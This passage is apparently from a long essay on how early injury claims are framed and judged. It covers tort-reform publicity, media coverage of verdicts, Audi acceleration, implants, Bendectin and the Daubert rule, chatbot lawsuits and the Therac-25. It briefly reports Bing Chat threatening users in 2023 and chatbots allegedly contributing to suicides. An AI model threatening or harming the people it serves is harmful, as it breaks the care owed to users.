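Teel's memo is the strongest piece of evidence for the campaign argument. He expected the message to fail if people knew who was paying for it, so the companies kept a relevant fact from the voters and potential jurors they hoped to persuade. But the budgets do not show who chose the stories that ATRA told. Tobacco companies were also only part of the movement, since engineers and doctors had their own worries about lawsuits. A Texas shopkeeper could join a CALA out of sincere annoyance at lawsuits and never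 learn who paid for its billboards.

### The pickle jar and the psychic

Real cases illustrate each of the four reframings. ATRA made an injury look trivial in the lead item on a web page of "horror stories", which Galanter downloaded in February 1998. According to ATRA, a West Virginia convenience store worker received $2,699,000 in punitive damages after she hurt her back opening a pickle jar.

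Galanter looked up the court's decision and found that the punitive damages had little to do with the pickle jar. The worker, Cheryl Vandevender, had sued her employer, Sheetz, over nearly five years of illegal conduct. Sheetz refused to accommodate her injury, fired her and then refused to rehire her. When she returned under a negotiated agreement, managers gave her tasks they knew could reinjure her. The company also retaliated against a manager whose testimony contradicted its position. West Virginia's highest court reduced the punitive damages to $2.2 million because it found too little evidence of malice in the firing, but it called the retaliation "willful, mean-spirited acts". One justice still thought the sum outrageous, and a reasonable reader might agree with him, but someone who knows only about the pickle jar can't judge whether it was.

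Of the ten stories on ATRA's page, only Vandevender's was about an individual who had won an award in court. Four described a claim without any legal outcome, one described a claim that a court had thrown out, and one described a case that had ended in a verdict for the defendant.

The best-known story about a claimant who wanted money is that of Judith Haimes, a Philadelphia psychic. She had an allergic reaction to dye that a hospital injected for a CAT scan, and she said the headaches that followed had ended her career. At trial in March 1986, Judge Leon Katz told the jurors to ignore the lost career and consider only the immediate reaction of nausea, welts and hives. They deliberated for 45 minutes and awarded her $600,000, plus $388,000 in interest. Katz threw out the award as "grossly excessive" that August. A second judge ended the case in 1989 by ruling that her medical expert was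 not qualified, and an appeals court agreed in January 1991.

Haimes therefore lost, but people kept repeating the story of the million-dollar verdict. President Reagan told it to a group of doctors in 1987, though he mentioned that a court had ordered a new trial. In July 1991 the writer Peter Huber used it in *Forbes* to attack bad expert testimony, and noted in his next sentence that the judge had thrown out the verdict. A month later the President's Council on Competitiveness quoted Huber's account but ended the quotation just before that sentence, and added that such stories were "becoming almost commonplace".

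That September Neal Cohen, a senior vice-president at APCO, explained in the *Journal of Commerce* how reformers could beat the trial lawyers. The first step was to make Haimes "into as notorious a public figure as Willie Horton", the convicted murderer featured in Republican attacks during the 1988 presidential election. Few documents connect a paid campaigner so directly to the treatment of one named claimant. This doesn't mean Haimes had a good case. Her claim failed for lack of expert evidence, and critics of juries can fairly object to the award. But the retellings got the result wrong, missing that a judge had corrected the jury within five months.

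### The telephone booth

On May 30, 1986, Reagan told ATRA's members in Washington about a Californian who was using a public telephone when an allegedly drunk driver lost control of her car and hit the booth (Reagan Library, 1986). "Now, it's no surprise that the injured man sued," Reagan said, but he added that his listeners might be startled that the man had sued the telephone company and associated firms. Reagan blamed Chief Justice Rose Bird's opinion that a jury could find the companies liable. Attorney General Edwin Meese had already called the case perhaps the "classic example" of misplaced liability in a speech on April 2 (Department of Justice, 1986).

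The Supreme Court of California described the accident in *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co* (1983). Shortly after midnight on November 2, 1974, Charles Bigbee was in a phone booth outside a liquor store in Inglewood, 15 feet from a six-lane road. He saw a car coming toward him and tried to get out, but the door jammed. A man standing beside the booth waited several seconds before running and still escaped. The defendant companies' own evidence established that Bigbee could have avoided injury if the door had opened.

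Another car had hit a booth at the same spot 20 months earlier. The companies then installed three steel posts between the booths and the parking lot, but none between the booths and the road. Bigbee had also sued the driver and the businesses that allegedly served her alcohol, and they had settled.

Reagan left out the door, the earlier crash and the suit against the driver. Without them, the crash looks like an isolated accident that no telephone company could have prevented. The companies made a similar argument in court, saying the risk was too unforeseeable for the case to go to a jury. The court ruled that reasonable people could differ about whether the companies should have foreseen such a crash, so a jury should decide. It did not find the companies liable. Reagan reported that ruling accurately, but he listed it among "outrageous legal outcomes" while the case was still unresolved.

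He could have made a respectable case against Bigbee without the omissions. Justice Kroninger, who dissented in part, pointed out that the booth stood beside a building on a straight, level road and was, if anything, safer from stray cars than the pavement. He warned that liability for the booth's location would go far toward making every roadside business an insurer against bad drivers. But his objection to the claim about location does not answer the claim about the jammed door. Bigbee's case was at least serious enough for a jury, so it is better evidence than Haimes's for the argument that publicity campaigns discredit valid claims.

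### Fast food and personal responsibility

In 2002 Caesar Barber, a 270-pound New Yorker, sued several fast food chains over his obesity and the health problems it caused. A group of teenagers brought a similar suit, *Pelman v. McDonald's*. The industry replied that the customers had only themselves to blame. A full-page magazine advertisement for the website ConsumerFreedom.com showed a huge bare belly hanging over a belt, with the text "He claims the food was too cheap so he ate too much!" and an invitation to learn about the erosion of personal responsibility.

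On Barber's side, John Banzhaf, a law professor who promoted such suits, had put the claim differently. He said the chains had not disclosed calories and fat, which other food sellers must do, and he wanted them to bear "some of the responsibility, not all". Comparative fault, which divides liability by each party's share of the blame, exists for claims of that kind.

Judge Robert Sweet dismissed the *Pelman* complaint in 2003 because a seller has no duty to warn about dangers that everyone already knows, and the teenagers had not adequately alleged a danger beyond common knowledge. He also remarked that the law should not protect people from their own excesses, which suited the industry but was broader than his reasoning. Sweet then suggested how the teenagers might allege a less obvious danger. He called Chicken McNuggets a "Frankenstein creation" of ingredients that no home cook would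 use, with twice the fat per ounce of a hamburger, and thought a reasonable customer might not know this.

He dismissed the revised complaint later that year. Among other problems, it left out what else the teenagers ate, how much they exercised and whether their illnesses ran in the family. An appeals court revived some of the claims in 2005 because such details were a matter for discovery. In 2010 the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action on behalf of many customers, and no jury ever decided whether the food had harmed anyone.

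McCann and Haltom studied 111 newspaper articles about obesity suits from 2002 and 2003. As they had expected, personal responsibility was the most common theme, but corporate responsibility and deception together appeared nearly as often, 284 times. The coverage was unbalanced in how it described people. Coders added points for flattering words and subtracted them for unflattering ones, and doubled the points for strong language or a prominent position. Plaintiffs and consumers ended with a net score of minus 657, and the companies with minus 137. The plaintiffs' lawyers scored minus 192, while defence lawyers scored minus 1, mostly because the articles rarely described them.

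These scores probably overstate the hostility. For example, the coders counted "overweight" as a negative word, although reporters covering an obesity suit have to say that the plaintiff is overweight. A small comparison in the study is more informative. Hindu vegetarians sued McDonald's for misrepresenting french fries that contained beef, and they won an apology and more than $10 million. In six articles about that dispute, the plaintiffs scored minus 40 and McDonald's minus 47, so the press treated them almost as negatively as a company that had admitted wrongdoing.

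The personal-responsibility argument against the obesity suits also had merit. McCann and Haltom, who sympathise with the plaintiffs, concede that the suits differed in three ways from the tobacco cases that inspired them. Researchers had not shown fast food to be addictive in the way nicotine is. Its effects are hard to separate from those of genes, exercise and the rest of a person's diet. An occasional burger does little harm, whereas even light smoking is dangerous. A juror who had never seen an industry advertisement could have rejected Barber's claim on those grounds.

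### How accurate stories can mislead

Newspaper coverage can mislead readers about lawsuits even without a publicity campaign. The RAND study of car makers, *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, counted 92 verdicts for plaintiffs and 259 for the defence, and the press ignored the defence verdicts. Plaintiffs won only 26 percent of the trials, but someone who relied on newspapers would have heard almost entirely about their victories. Larger awards got more coverage, as did cases with punitive damages, whatever the size of the award.

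Daniel Bailis and Robert MacCoun took 249 articles on injury litigation, published between 1980 and 1990 in *Time*, *Newsweek*, *Fortune*, *Forbes* and *Business Week*, and compared the cases in them with court data. MacCoun summarises the results in *Media Reporting of Jury Verdicts* (2005). The court figures for trials below come from 75 state courts in 1992.

| | Magazine articles | Court data |
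|---|---|---|
| Trials won by plaintiffs | 85% | 50% |
| Average award | $5.9 million | $408,000 |
| Median award | $1.75 million | $51,000 |
| Cases about car accidents | 2% | 60% of suits filed |
| Cases about products or medical malpractice | 74% | 11% of suits filed |

The median award in the magazines was about 34 times the median in court. Part of that gap arises because magazines prefer product and malpractice cases, which had higher court medians of $260,000 and $201,000. Compared with those medians, the ratio is closer to seven or nine. That is still a large exaggeration, even though every article may have been correct.

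Suppose a state has 100 injury trials in a year. Defendants win 50, and plaintiffs win 45 awards of $50,000 and five of $3 million. A newspaper with limited space accurately covers the five largest awards. Its readers will conclude that plaintiffs always win and that a typical award is $3 million, when half of plaintiffs get nothing and most of the others get $50,000. An editor has no mistake to correct, because only the readers' overall impression is wrong.

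MacCoun once favoured a political explanation for this pattern but came to doubt it. Awards cannot fall below zero and have no upper limit, so only a plaintiff's victory can be spectacular. People notice extremes, and journalists choose interesting cases. These factors are enough to produce the whole pattern in the table without a campaign or a biased press. He also questions whether the distortion helps reformers, since stories that make huge awards seem common might encourage injured people to sue.

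His argument is a serious objection to treating slanted coverage as proof that a campaign succeeded, but it explains individual stories less well. Reporters' taste for extreme cases explains why they noticed Haimes's verdict in 1986, but not why a presidential council cut the judge's ruling from a quotation five years later. Most likely, reporters picked out unusual cases as they ordinarily do, and campaigners then chose among those cases, trimmed the stories further and paid to repeat them.

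### From tobacco to AI

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for more evidence can delay AI rules, as they once delayed rules on cigarettes. They draw on Oreskes and Conway's account of how industries promoted biased science and insisted that it was too early to act on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that AI companies influence the evidence about AI, because they fund or employ many of the researchers who study it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Firms also have a legal reason to avoid keeping records. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a design risk may later help an opposing lawyer. If governments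 wait for evidence before requiring anything of AI companies, the companies that hold the evidence have little reason to produce it.

The proposed remedy depends on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these generate information at a fairly low cost. They respond to the objection that such information might lead to stricter regulation by saying that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

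The comparison with tobacco is strongest on control of information. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, used internal documents to examine how industry lawyers helped select research projects. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". AI developers also hold data that outsiders need, and they too can gain from delay.

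The comparison with tobacco fits less well on the state of the science. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three calls for caution came from the AI debate. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". But the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting evidence that already existed. The AI example, a 2024 letter from members of Congress, concerned mass-casualty risks that nobody had yet observed. The ozone layer is a closer precedent, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. Similar wording is also weak evidence of motive, since an honest scientist and a paid sceptic may both say that the data are uncertain.

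The tobacco companies' own files exposed them, and Casper and colleagues cite nothing comparable from AI firms. They do show that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers deserved to know about the ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong, and the same article called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp.

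For injuries to individual users, fast food may be a better comparison than cigarettes. A chatbot's effects on someone like Vance are hard to separate from those of her illness, her sleep and the rest of her life, and most conversations do no harm. Both facts make causation difficult to prove, even if every company is candid. They also strengthen the case for incident reports, which could clear a company as well as count against it.

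## The argument that early harm claims often deserve doubt

Many people who distrust early injury claims have their own reasons and were never part of an industry campaign. Ted Frank, a lawyer who defended car makers in two suits over sudden acceleration, later wrote about lawsuits for the blog Overlawyered. In an interview that Overlawyered quoted, he agreed that plenty of inaccuracies surround the Liebeck story, but he still thinks her claim should never have reached a jury and that courts do lasting damage when they let weak claims through.

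### What weak suits cost

Suppose ten people bring the same groundless claim over injuries worth $100,000 each. Nine juries reject it and the tenth awards $1 million. The company pays as much as if it had compensated all ten in full. Frank calls this result "lottery litigation" on Overlawyered and writes that the tenth jury "undoes the work of the juries that exonerated the defendant".

American injury lawyers have good reason to turn away clients who are likely to lose, even if an occasional case could bring a large award. They usually take a share of any award, often a third, and get nothing if they lose. A third of $1 million would probably not cover the cost of ten product trials with expert witnesses. Weak claims are more worth bringing when each one costs less, as when thousands of plaintiffs share one judge and one set of experts. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform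 has pressed courts to check the basic facts of each claim early in such proceedings.

Defence costs also push companies to settle. In most American cases each side pays its own lawyers, even if it wins, so a company that expects to spend $400,000 defeating a bad claim saves money by paying $50,000 to end it. Frank compares such demands to a protection racket. But a company that expects more similar claims has a reason to fight, since paying one claim easily attracts others. McDonald's had settled earlier burn claims, yet it offered Liebeck $800 and went to trial.

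Companies pass some of these costs on to customers. ATRA says "excessive tort costs" cost an American family $5,215 a year and calls this a "tort tax". A reader named Craig Jordan answered this kind of argument in a comment under Frank's article. He wrote that any system of safety regulation costs money, and that talk of a hidden tax leaves out the injuries companies prevent because they fear lawsuits. Without an estimate of how many injuries they prevent, nobody can tell whether $5,215 is too much.

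Frank's objection is also moral. He thinks tort law exists to deter wrongdoing, and that courts have turned it into an inefficient way of compensating injured people with money from innocent bystanders. In his view, someone who spills her own coffee is usually at fault. He adds that warnings offer sellers little protection, because a jury can always imagine a bigger one, and printing too many makes the important one easy to miss. Comparative fault addresses part of this objection, since Liebeck bore a fifth of her own loss. The rest depends on what the buyer knows, because a customer can accept the risk of a burn without imagining that coffee could put her in hospital for skin grafts.

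### Audi and sudden acceleration

In the 1980s, owners of the Audi 5000 reported that the car had accelerated at full power when they shifted out of park, and that the brakes would not stop it. Multinational Monitor (1987) reports that 107 customers had complained to Audi about such accidents by early 1982. Audi's importer reshaped the accelerator pedal and raised the brake pedal, but the complaints continued. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a later National Academies review, gives a rate of 556 complaints per 100,000 Audi 5000s, against 28 for cars in general. Publicity accounts for some of that gap. In November 1986, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* featured a mother whose Audi had killed her six-year-old son, along with a car that an expert had rigged to accelerate by itself.

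Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 in 1984 to 12,000 by the early 1990s, according to Jalopnik's *You Can Blame 60 Minutes For 'Unintended Acceleration'*. The dollar also lost much of its value against the German mark in those years, so the scare may not explain the whole fall. Peter Huber, who helped spread the story of the psychic, reported in *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (*Wall Street Journal*, 1989) that more than 140 lawsuits claimed over $5 billion, a total he considered unreal. The largest sought compensation for about 300,000 owners because the controversy itself had lowered their cars' resale value.

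The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked government researchers to find the cause of reported sudden acceleration in cars. Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, studied ten models from several manufacturers. They reasoned that a mechanical failure should leave evidence and that an intermittent electronic failure should be reproducible in tests. They had cruise controls tested under extreme temperatures, unsteady power and radio interference, and found no failure that matched the reports. A single fault in the 1983 Audi's cruise control could in theory have opened the throttle, but nobody had documented a case. Only a handful of the thousands of reported cars showed physical signs of brake failure. They concluded that when a car had no evident fault, the driver had most probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both pedals at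 once.

The drivers may well have been sincere, since a person who thinks her foot is on the brake will press harder when the car speeds up. The mother from *60 Minutes* insisted on air that she had been braking. When her $48 million claim went to trial in Ohio in 1988, Huber reports, a police officer and other witnesses testified that she had said after the accident that her foot slipped off the brake. The jury found no defect.

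Huber concluded that there was "nothing wrong with the car", but the government researchers did not go that far. They found that faults in the idle stabiliser, a device that keeps a resting engine running steadily, could accelerate some Audis at up to 0.3 g for just under two seconds, enough to reach about 13 miles an hour. This could startle a driver into hitting the wrong pedal. Every car they measured that had a high complaint rate also had pedals that made this mistake easier, although some cars with similar pedals drew few complaints.

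Manufacturers began fitting a shift interlock, which keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake, and complaints dropped. An interlock would not fix a runaway engine, so the drop supports the theory that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. The drop also means a fairly simple design change could have prevented many of the accidents.

Plaintiffs' lawyers had by then moved from blaming the electronics to blaming the pedals, and Huber accused them of "bait and switch". One California jury awarded $3.5 million on the pedal theory, and Audi appealed. Changing a theory when the evidence changes is reasonable, and the government findings gave the pedal theory some support. But if a client had already sworn that her foot was on the brake, her testimony conflicted with the new theory.

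Some critics still reject the official explanation. *NHTSAs 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause of Audi 5000 SAI is Wrong* (2025), a paper on the website of the Center for Auto Safety, objects that investigators found the brakes working after the incidents, whereas drivers had complained of weak brakes during them. It also objects that the agency has cited the 1989 conclusion ever since to refuse new investigations. The objection about new investigations has some force, because cars have changed. The objection about the brakes would require them to fail and then repair themselves, and Pollard and Sussman looked for a way this could happen but found none.

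### Silicone breast implants

Breast implant manufacturers agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims of harm before anyone had published a large study. Women alleged that silicone leaking from their implants had caused diseases in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, such as lupus and scleroderma. In December 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded one of them, Mariann Hopkins, $7.3 million against the manufacturer Dow Corning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted silicone implants the next year because the makers had not shown that the implants were safe. In the spring of 1994 manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion. More than 400,000 women registered for it, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

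In June 1994, shortly after the settlement, Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a comparison of 749 women with implants and 1,498 women from the same Minnesota county without them. Five women with implants and ten without developed one of the diseases in question, which is the same rate in both groups. Because the diseases are so rare, the study could not rule out a doubled risk. Later studies covered far more women. In 1998, four scientists appointed by a federal judge to review the research found no convincing link between implants and these diseases, and an Institute of Medicine committee agreed in 1999. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on general sale in 2006.

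The women's lawyers could fairly answer that companies had sold implants for some thirty years without doing such a study. The 1999 committee also found that ruptures, painful hardening and repeat operations were common. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link with a rare lymphoma, and in 2019 one maker recalled its textured implants worldwide. None of this supports the claim about lupus. If a company doesn't test its product, nobody knows the risks, and showing that a particular disease is one of them requires separate evidence.

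### Bendectin and the Daubert rule

Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, is an even better example for the sceptics, because the manufacturer won almost every important ruling, yet the drug left the market. About 30 million women took it between 1956 and 1983. Parents began suing in the 1970s, alleging that it caused birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs. Merrell Dow, the manufacturer, withdrew it in 1983, blaming the cost of insurance and lawsuits. The company offered $120 million to settle the claims, but an appeals court blocked the settlement. In 1985 a Cincinnati jury that considered causation for more than 800 cases together found for the company. A Washington jury awarded one family $95 million in 1987, but an appeals court overturned the award.

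About 3 percent of babies have a major birth defect, regardless of what medicines their mothers take. Among 30 million pregnancies exposed to the morning sickness drug Bendectin, that rate would produce around 900,000 children with major defects, whose mothers could sincerely suspect the drug. By the early 1990s researchers had published more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused malformations in humans. Birth defects did not become rarer after the drug left the market. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved a pill with the same two ingredients.

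The early suspicion was still reasonable. Merrell had distributed thalidomide, which does cause limb defects, to American doctors for trials, and in 1964 it pleaded no contest to charges of giving the government false data about a cholesterol drug. The lawyers who kept suing after the studies had accumulated are harder to defend.

One of the later suits, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, changed American law. It concerned two boys with serious birth defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller. Their experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and new analyses of published data. Lower courts rejected this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced general acceptance with a broader inquiry, in which the trial judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable and whether the testimony fits the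 question in the case. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

A psychiatrist's opinion that warm replies can sway a lonely person would not be enough for Vance to meet this rule. Her expert would also have to explain how anyone could check it, for example by comparing companion app users with similar people who do not use the apps.

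When the Daubert case returned to the appeals court, the judges set a demanding threshold for such comparisons by requiring evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of harm. Suppose that in any three months 10 of every 1,000 people with epilepsy stop taking their pills, and that among Duskwell's users the figure is 15. Ten of those 15 would have stopped anyway, so the app accounts for a third of the cases, and any one user's claim that it was the cause is probably false. In general, if RR is the risk among users divided by the risk among everyone else, the product accounts for (RR − 1)/RR of the cases among users, so a user's claim is more likely true than not only when RR exceeds 2.

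If this arithmetic were applied strictly, Duskwell would not have to pay any of the 15, although it had caused five of the injuries. A person's own history can also change the odds. A user who had never missed a dose, and whose messages show her changing her mind mid-conversation, differs from the average user. Vance, however, had earlier gone a month without pills, which would shift the odds against her. Courts disagree about whether to require a doubled risk, and state courts apply their own versions of the expert rule.

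The rule is hardest on people who make early claims. The Bendectin families lost with 30 studies against them. Someone in Vance's position would also have to satisfy the judge, possibly with no studies on either side.

### Chatbot suits as mass torts

Lawyers who defend companies expect this to be the main obstacle for the people now suing AI developers. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) compares the suits against OpenAI with mass torts over social media and drugs, in which many people bring similar injury claims. The law firm predicts such cases may survive early motions but then depend on whether judges admit the expert testimony and whether each plaintiff can prove her own case. Some cases may be dismissed before reaching those questions. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings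 had designed an addictive platform, because the state's law required a physical injury.

Comparisons with earlier mass torts can favour either side. A commentary in The National Law Review predicts that AI litigation will follow the "playbook" of tobacco, opioids and asbestos, all of which injured people on a vast scale. Bendectin was also a mass tort, but the evidence did not show that it caused the birth defects blamed on it. Anyone who cites only Bendectin, or only asbestos, is choosing examples selectively, much as ATRA did with its pickle jar.

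Defence lawyers also worry about the size of awards. IADC's *Civil Justice Response Committee Newsletter* (2026), from an association of corporate and insurance defence lawyers, describes companies as increasingly focused on "supersized jury verdicts". Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, think AI suits are starting to resemble the drug and vehicle cases that produced such verdicts. They say plaintiffs' lawyers leave out the technical detail and tell jurors that the company "chose speed to market over safety", and the disclaimers then get less attention. This is strategic framing on behalf of the injured, but Ulmer and colleagues also say that by this stage discovery has produced the company's design discussions and test data. A developer whose files show careful testing could use them to give jurors a good account of its own.

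Sceptics suspect that lawyers are generating some of the lawsuits. Clay Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, expects more suits partly because numerous firms are building practices around AI and suicide (*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, 2026). He quotes one firm's invitation to anyone harmed by a chatbot to "contact us today". Advertising of this kind will attract weak claims, although it is also how people with good claims find a lawyer. Calvert adds that many factors influence suicide, so causation will be a separate problem in every case.

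On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the suits shared counsel and contained large identical passages. They therefore should not count as eight independent investigations that reached the same result. The repetition is not evidence against the allegations either, because the states are suing over the same product.

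Florida had sued OpenAI earlier in the year, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) describes the suit as a likely "playbook" for other plaintiffs and a signal to lawmakers about "purported problems" that they might ban. He avoids endorsing the allegations, but he thinks nobody can ignore the suit, whether Florida wins or loses. If he is right, unproved allegations could influence legislation before any court has tested them. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by holding hearings and demanding records themselves, which may be quicker than waiting for a trial.

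Calvert also argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, which would defeat most injury claims over it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) agrees and criticises a "panic over AI outputs", but urges AI firms to take the cases "extremely seriously". In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of one suit, that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if higher courts accept this defence, it gives no reason to doubt that an injury happened or that a chatbot caused it, because it would block true claims as well as false ones.

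### Fear of AI as a moral panic

Critics who call early harm claims a "panic" are making a separate argument, about the public rather than the lawyers. Sociologists use "moral panic" for an episode in which the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn the supposed threat, and governments respond with measures that outlast the alarm. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights in Expression, cites the hundreds of complaints that followed Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about an alien invasion, along with early fears about comic books, television and the web. It concludes that "early panic rarely aligns with long-term reality." But most people now consider all of these media harmless, and the list would support a different conclusion if it included products that proved harmful, such as cigarettes.

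Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* applies this argument to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a romantic chatbot. Families brought similar suits over songs by Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest, the online game *EverQuest* and a Netflix drama. Those suits generally failed because courts treated the works as protected speech and the families could not prove causation. Freethink's writer thinks the Garcia chat logs show that the bot discouraged suicide when the boy raised it, and that the public story claims more than the logs or the research support.

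The precedents are weaker than they look because a chatbot, unlike a song, can respond to what a person has just disclosed. Freethink partly concedes this by suggesting that the company's failure to alert anyone might count as negligence. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so no jury will decide which side read the logs correctly. Freethink's most useful proposal is that researchers agree in advance on what findings would show that chatbots harm young people, then run studies large enough to produce them. That would stop both alarmed parents and defensive companies from changing the standard of proof afterwards.

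Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, also describe a moral panic, but they blame the industry for much of it. They argue that "AI" covers so many systems that people fear a single imaginary agent. Executives encourage the fear because a product that could destroy civilisation seems powerful and therefore valuable. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to the concrete harms of particular systems and to the people who built them.

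Luccioni and LaCroix infer the executives' motives, and a warning that serves a company's interests can still be correct. They acknowledge that some of the field's most respected researchers have given similar warnings. It is also unclear how much attention the fear has diverted, since suits over specific injuries have multiplied while talk of catastrophe has grown. Their argument does not support dismissing a claimant like Vance as part of the panic, because her complaint about a named app, a missing safeguard and a broken hip describes the kind of concrete harm they think the panic obscures.

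## Software failures that were first blamed on users and operators

The evidence largely supported the investigators who traced Audi's sudden acceleration to driver error. In other disputes, a company blamed the user or operator, or insisted that its machine could not have failed, but later evidence pointed to the software.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage of them. The term compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes that this can happen unintentionally or by design. According to an *Observer* column on the blog Memex, Elish's cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots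 of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

The term applies to people who had limited control over the system, but they may still have made mistakes. Prosecutors said the Uber driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber faced no criminal charge. Even if she was inattentive, it is fair to ask why the company relied on one bored person to catch its software's errors.

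### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Eleven of the machines went into hospitals in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

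On June 3, 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, made the first complaint during her treatment. She felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without first spreading it out to a safe strength, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. He later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical dose of about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. The machine's printout feature was off that day, so she had no paper record of the treatment.

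In January 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about a patient with striped burns on her hip. The staff had wondered whether her heating pad had caused them, but an X-ray of the pad showed that its wires did not match the stripes. AECL answered that the damage could not have come from "any malfunction of the Therac-25 or by any operator error". It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

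AECL denied that the machine could have caused the injury and presented the case as an isolated one, rather than blaming the operators. But the company already knew about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July, and the Marietta patient had sued it in November, though AECL later said it had not received her lawsuit until March 1986. The Yakima staff stopped looking for the cause and recorded it as unknown.

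The engineers may have believed what they wrote. After the Hamilton accident they suspected a faulty switch, redesigned it and told hospitals that the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But they had been unable to reproduce the switch failure, and the calculation behind their confidence ignored the software, which was the part that was failing. The company's 1983 safety analysis had also left out programming errors.

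On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when a second burst hit him.

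Two AECL engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital resumed treatments on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and the machine burned a second man; both men died of their overdoses.

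The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then took the machine out of service and worked through the accident with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the error appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he was fast enough to produce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer phoned to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL soon measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine. The teaching site Computing Cases reproduces Hager's step-by-step instructions, which begin with setting up the room.

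After the operator filled in the screen, the computer spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steer the beam. Because of a programming mistake, it checked for changes to the prescription only at the start of that period. If the operator changed "x" (X-ray) to "e" (electron) and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the display showed the correction, and another part of the program moved the machine's turntable to the electron position. But the beam kept its X-ray settings. X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times stronger, because a metal filter on the turntable absorbs much of it. In the electron position, there was no filter between the beam and the patient. The radiation also overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed an underdose.

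The operator made a typing error and corrected it, which is an ordinary use of a keyboard. She then resumed treatment after a "Malfunction 54" message that she did not understand and that no document at the hospital explained. One operator testified that machines stopped so often that she had become insensitive to the stops, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

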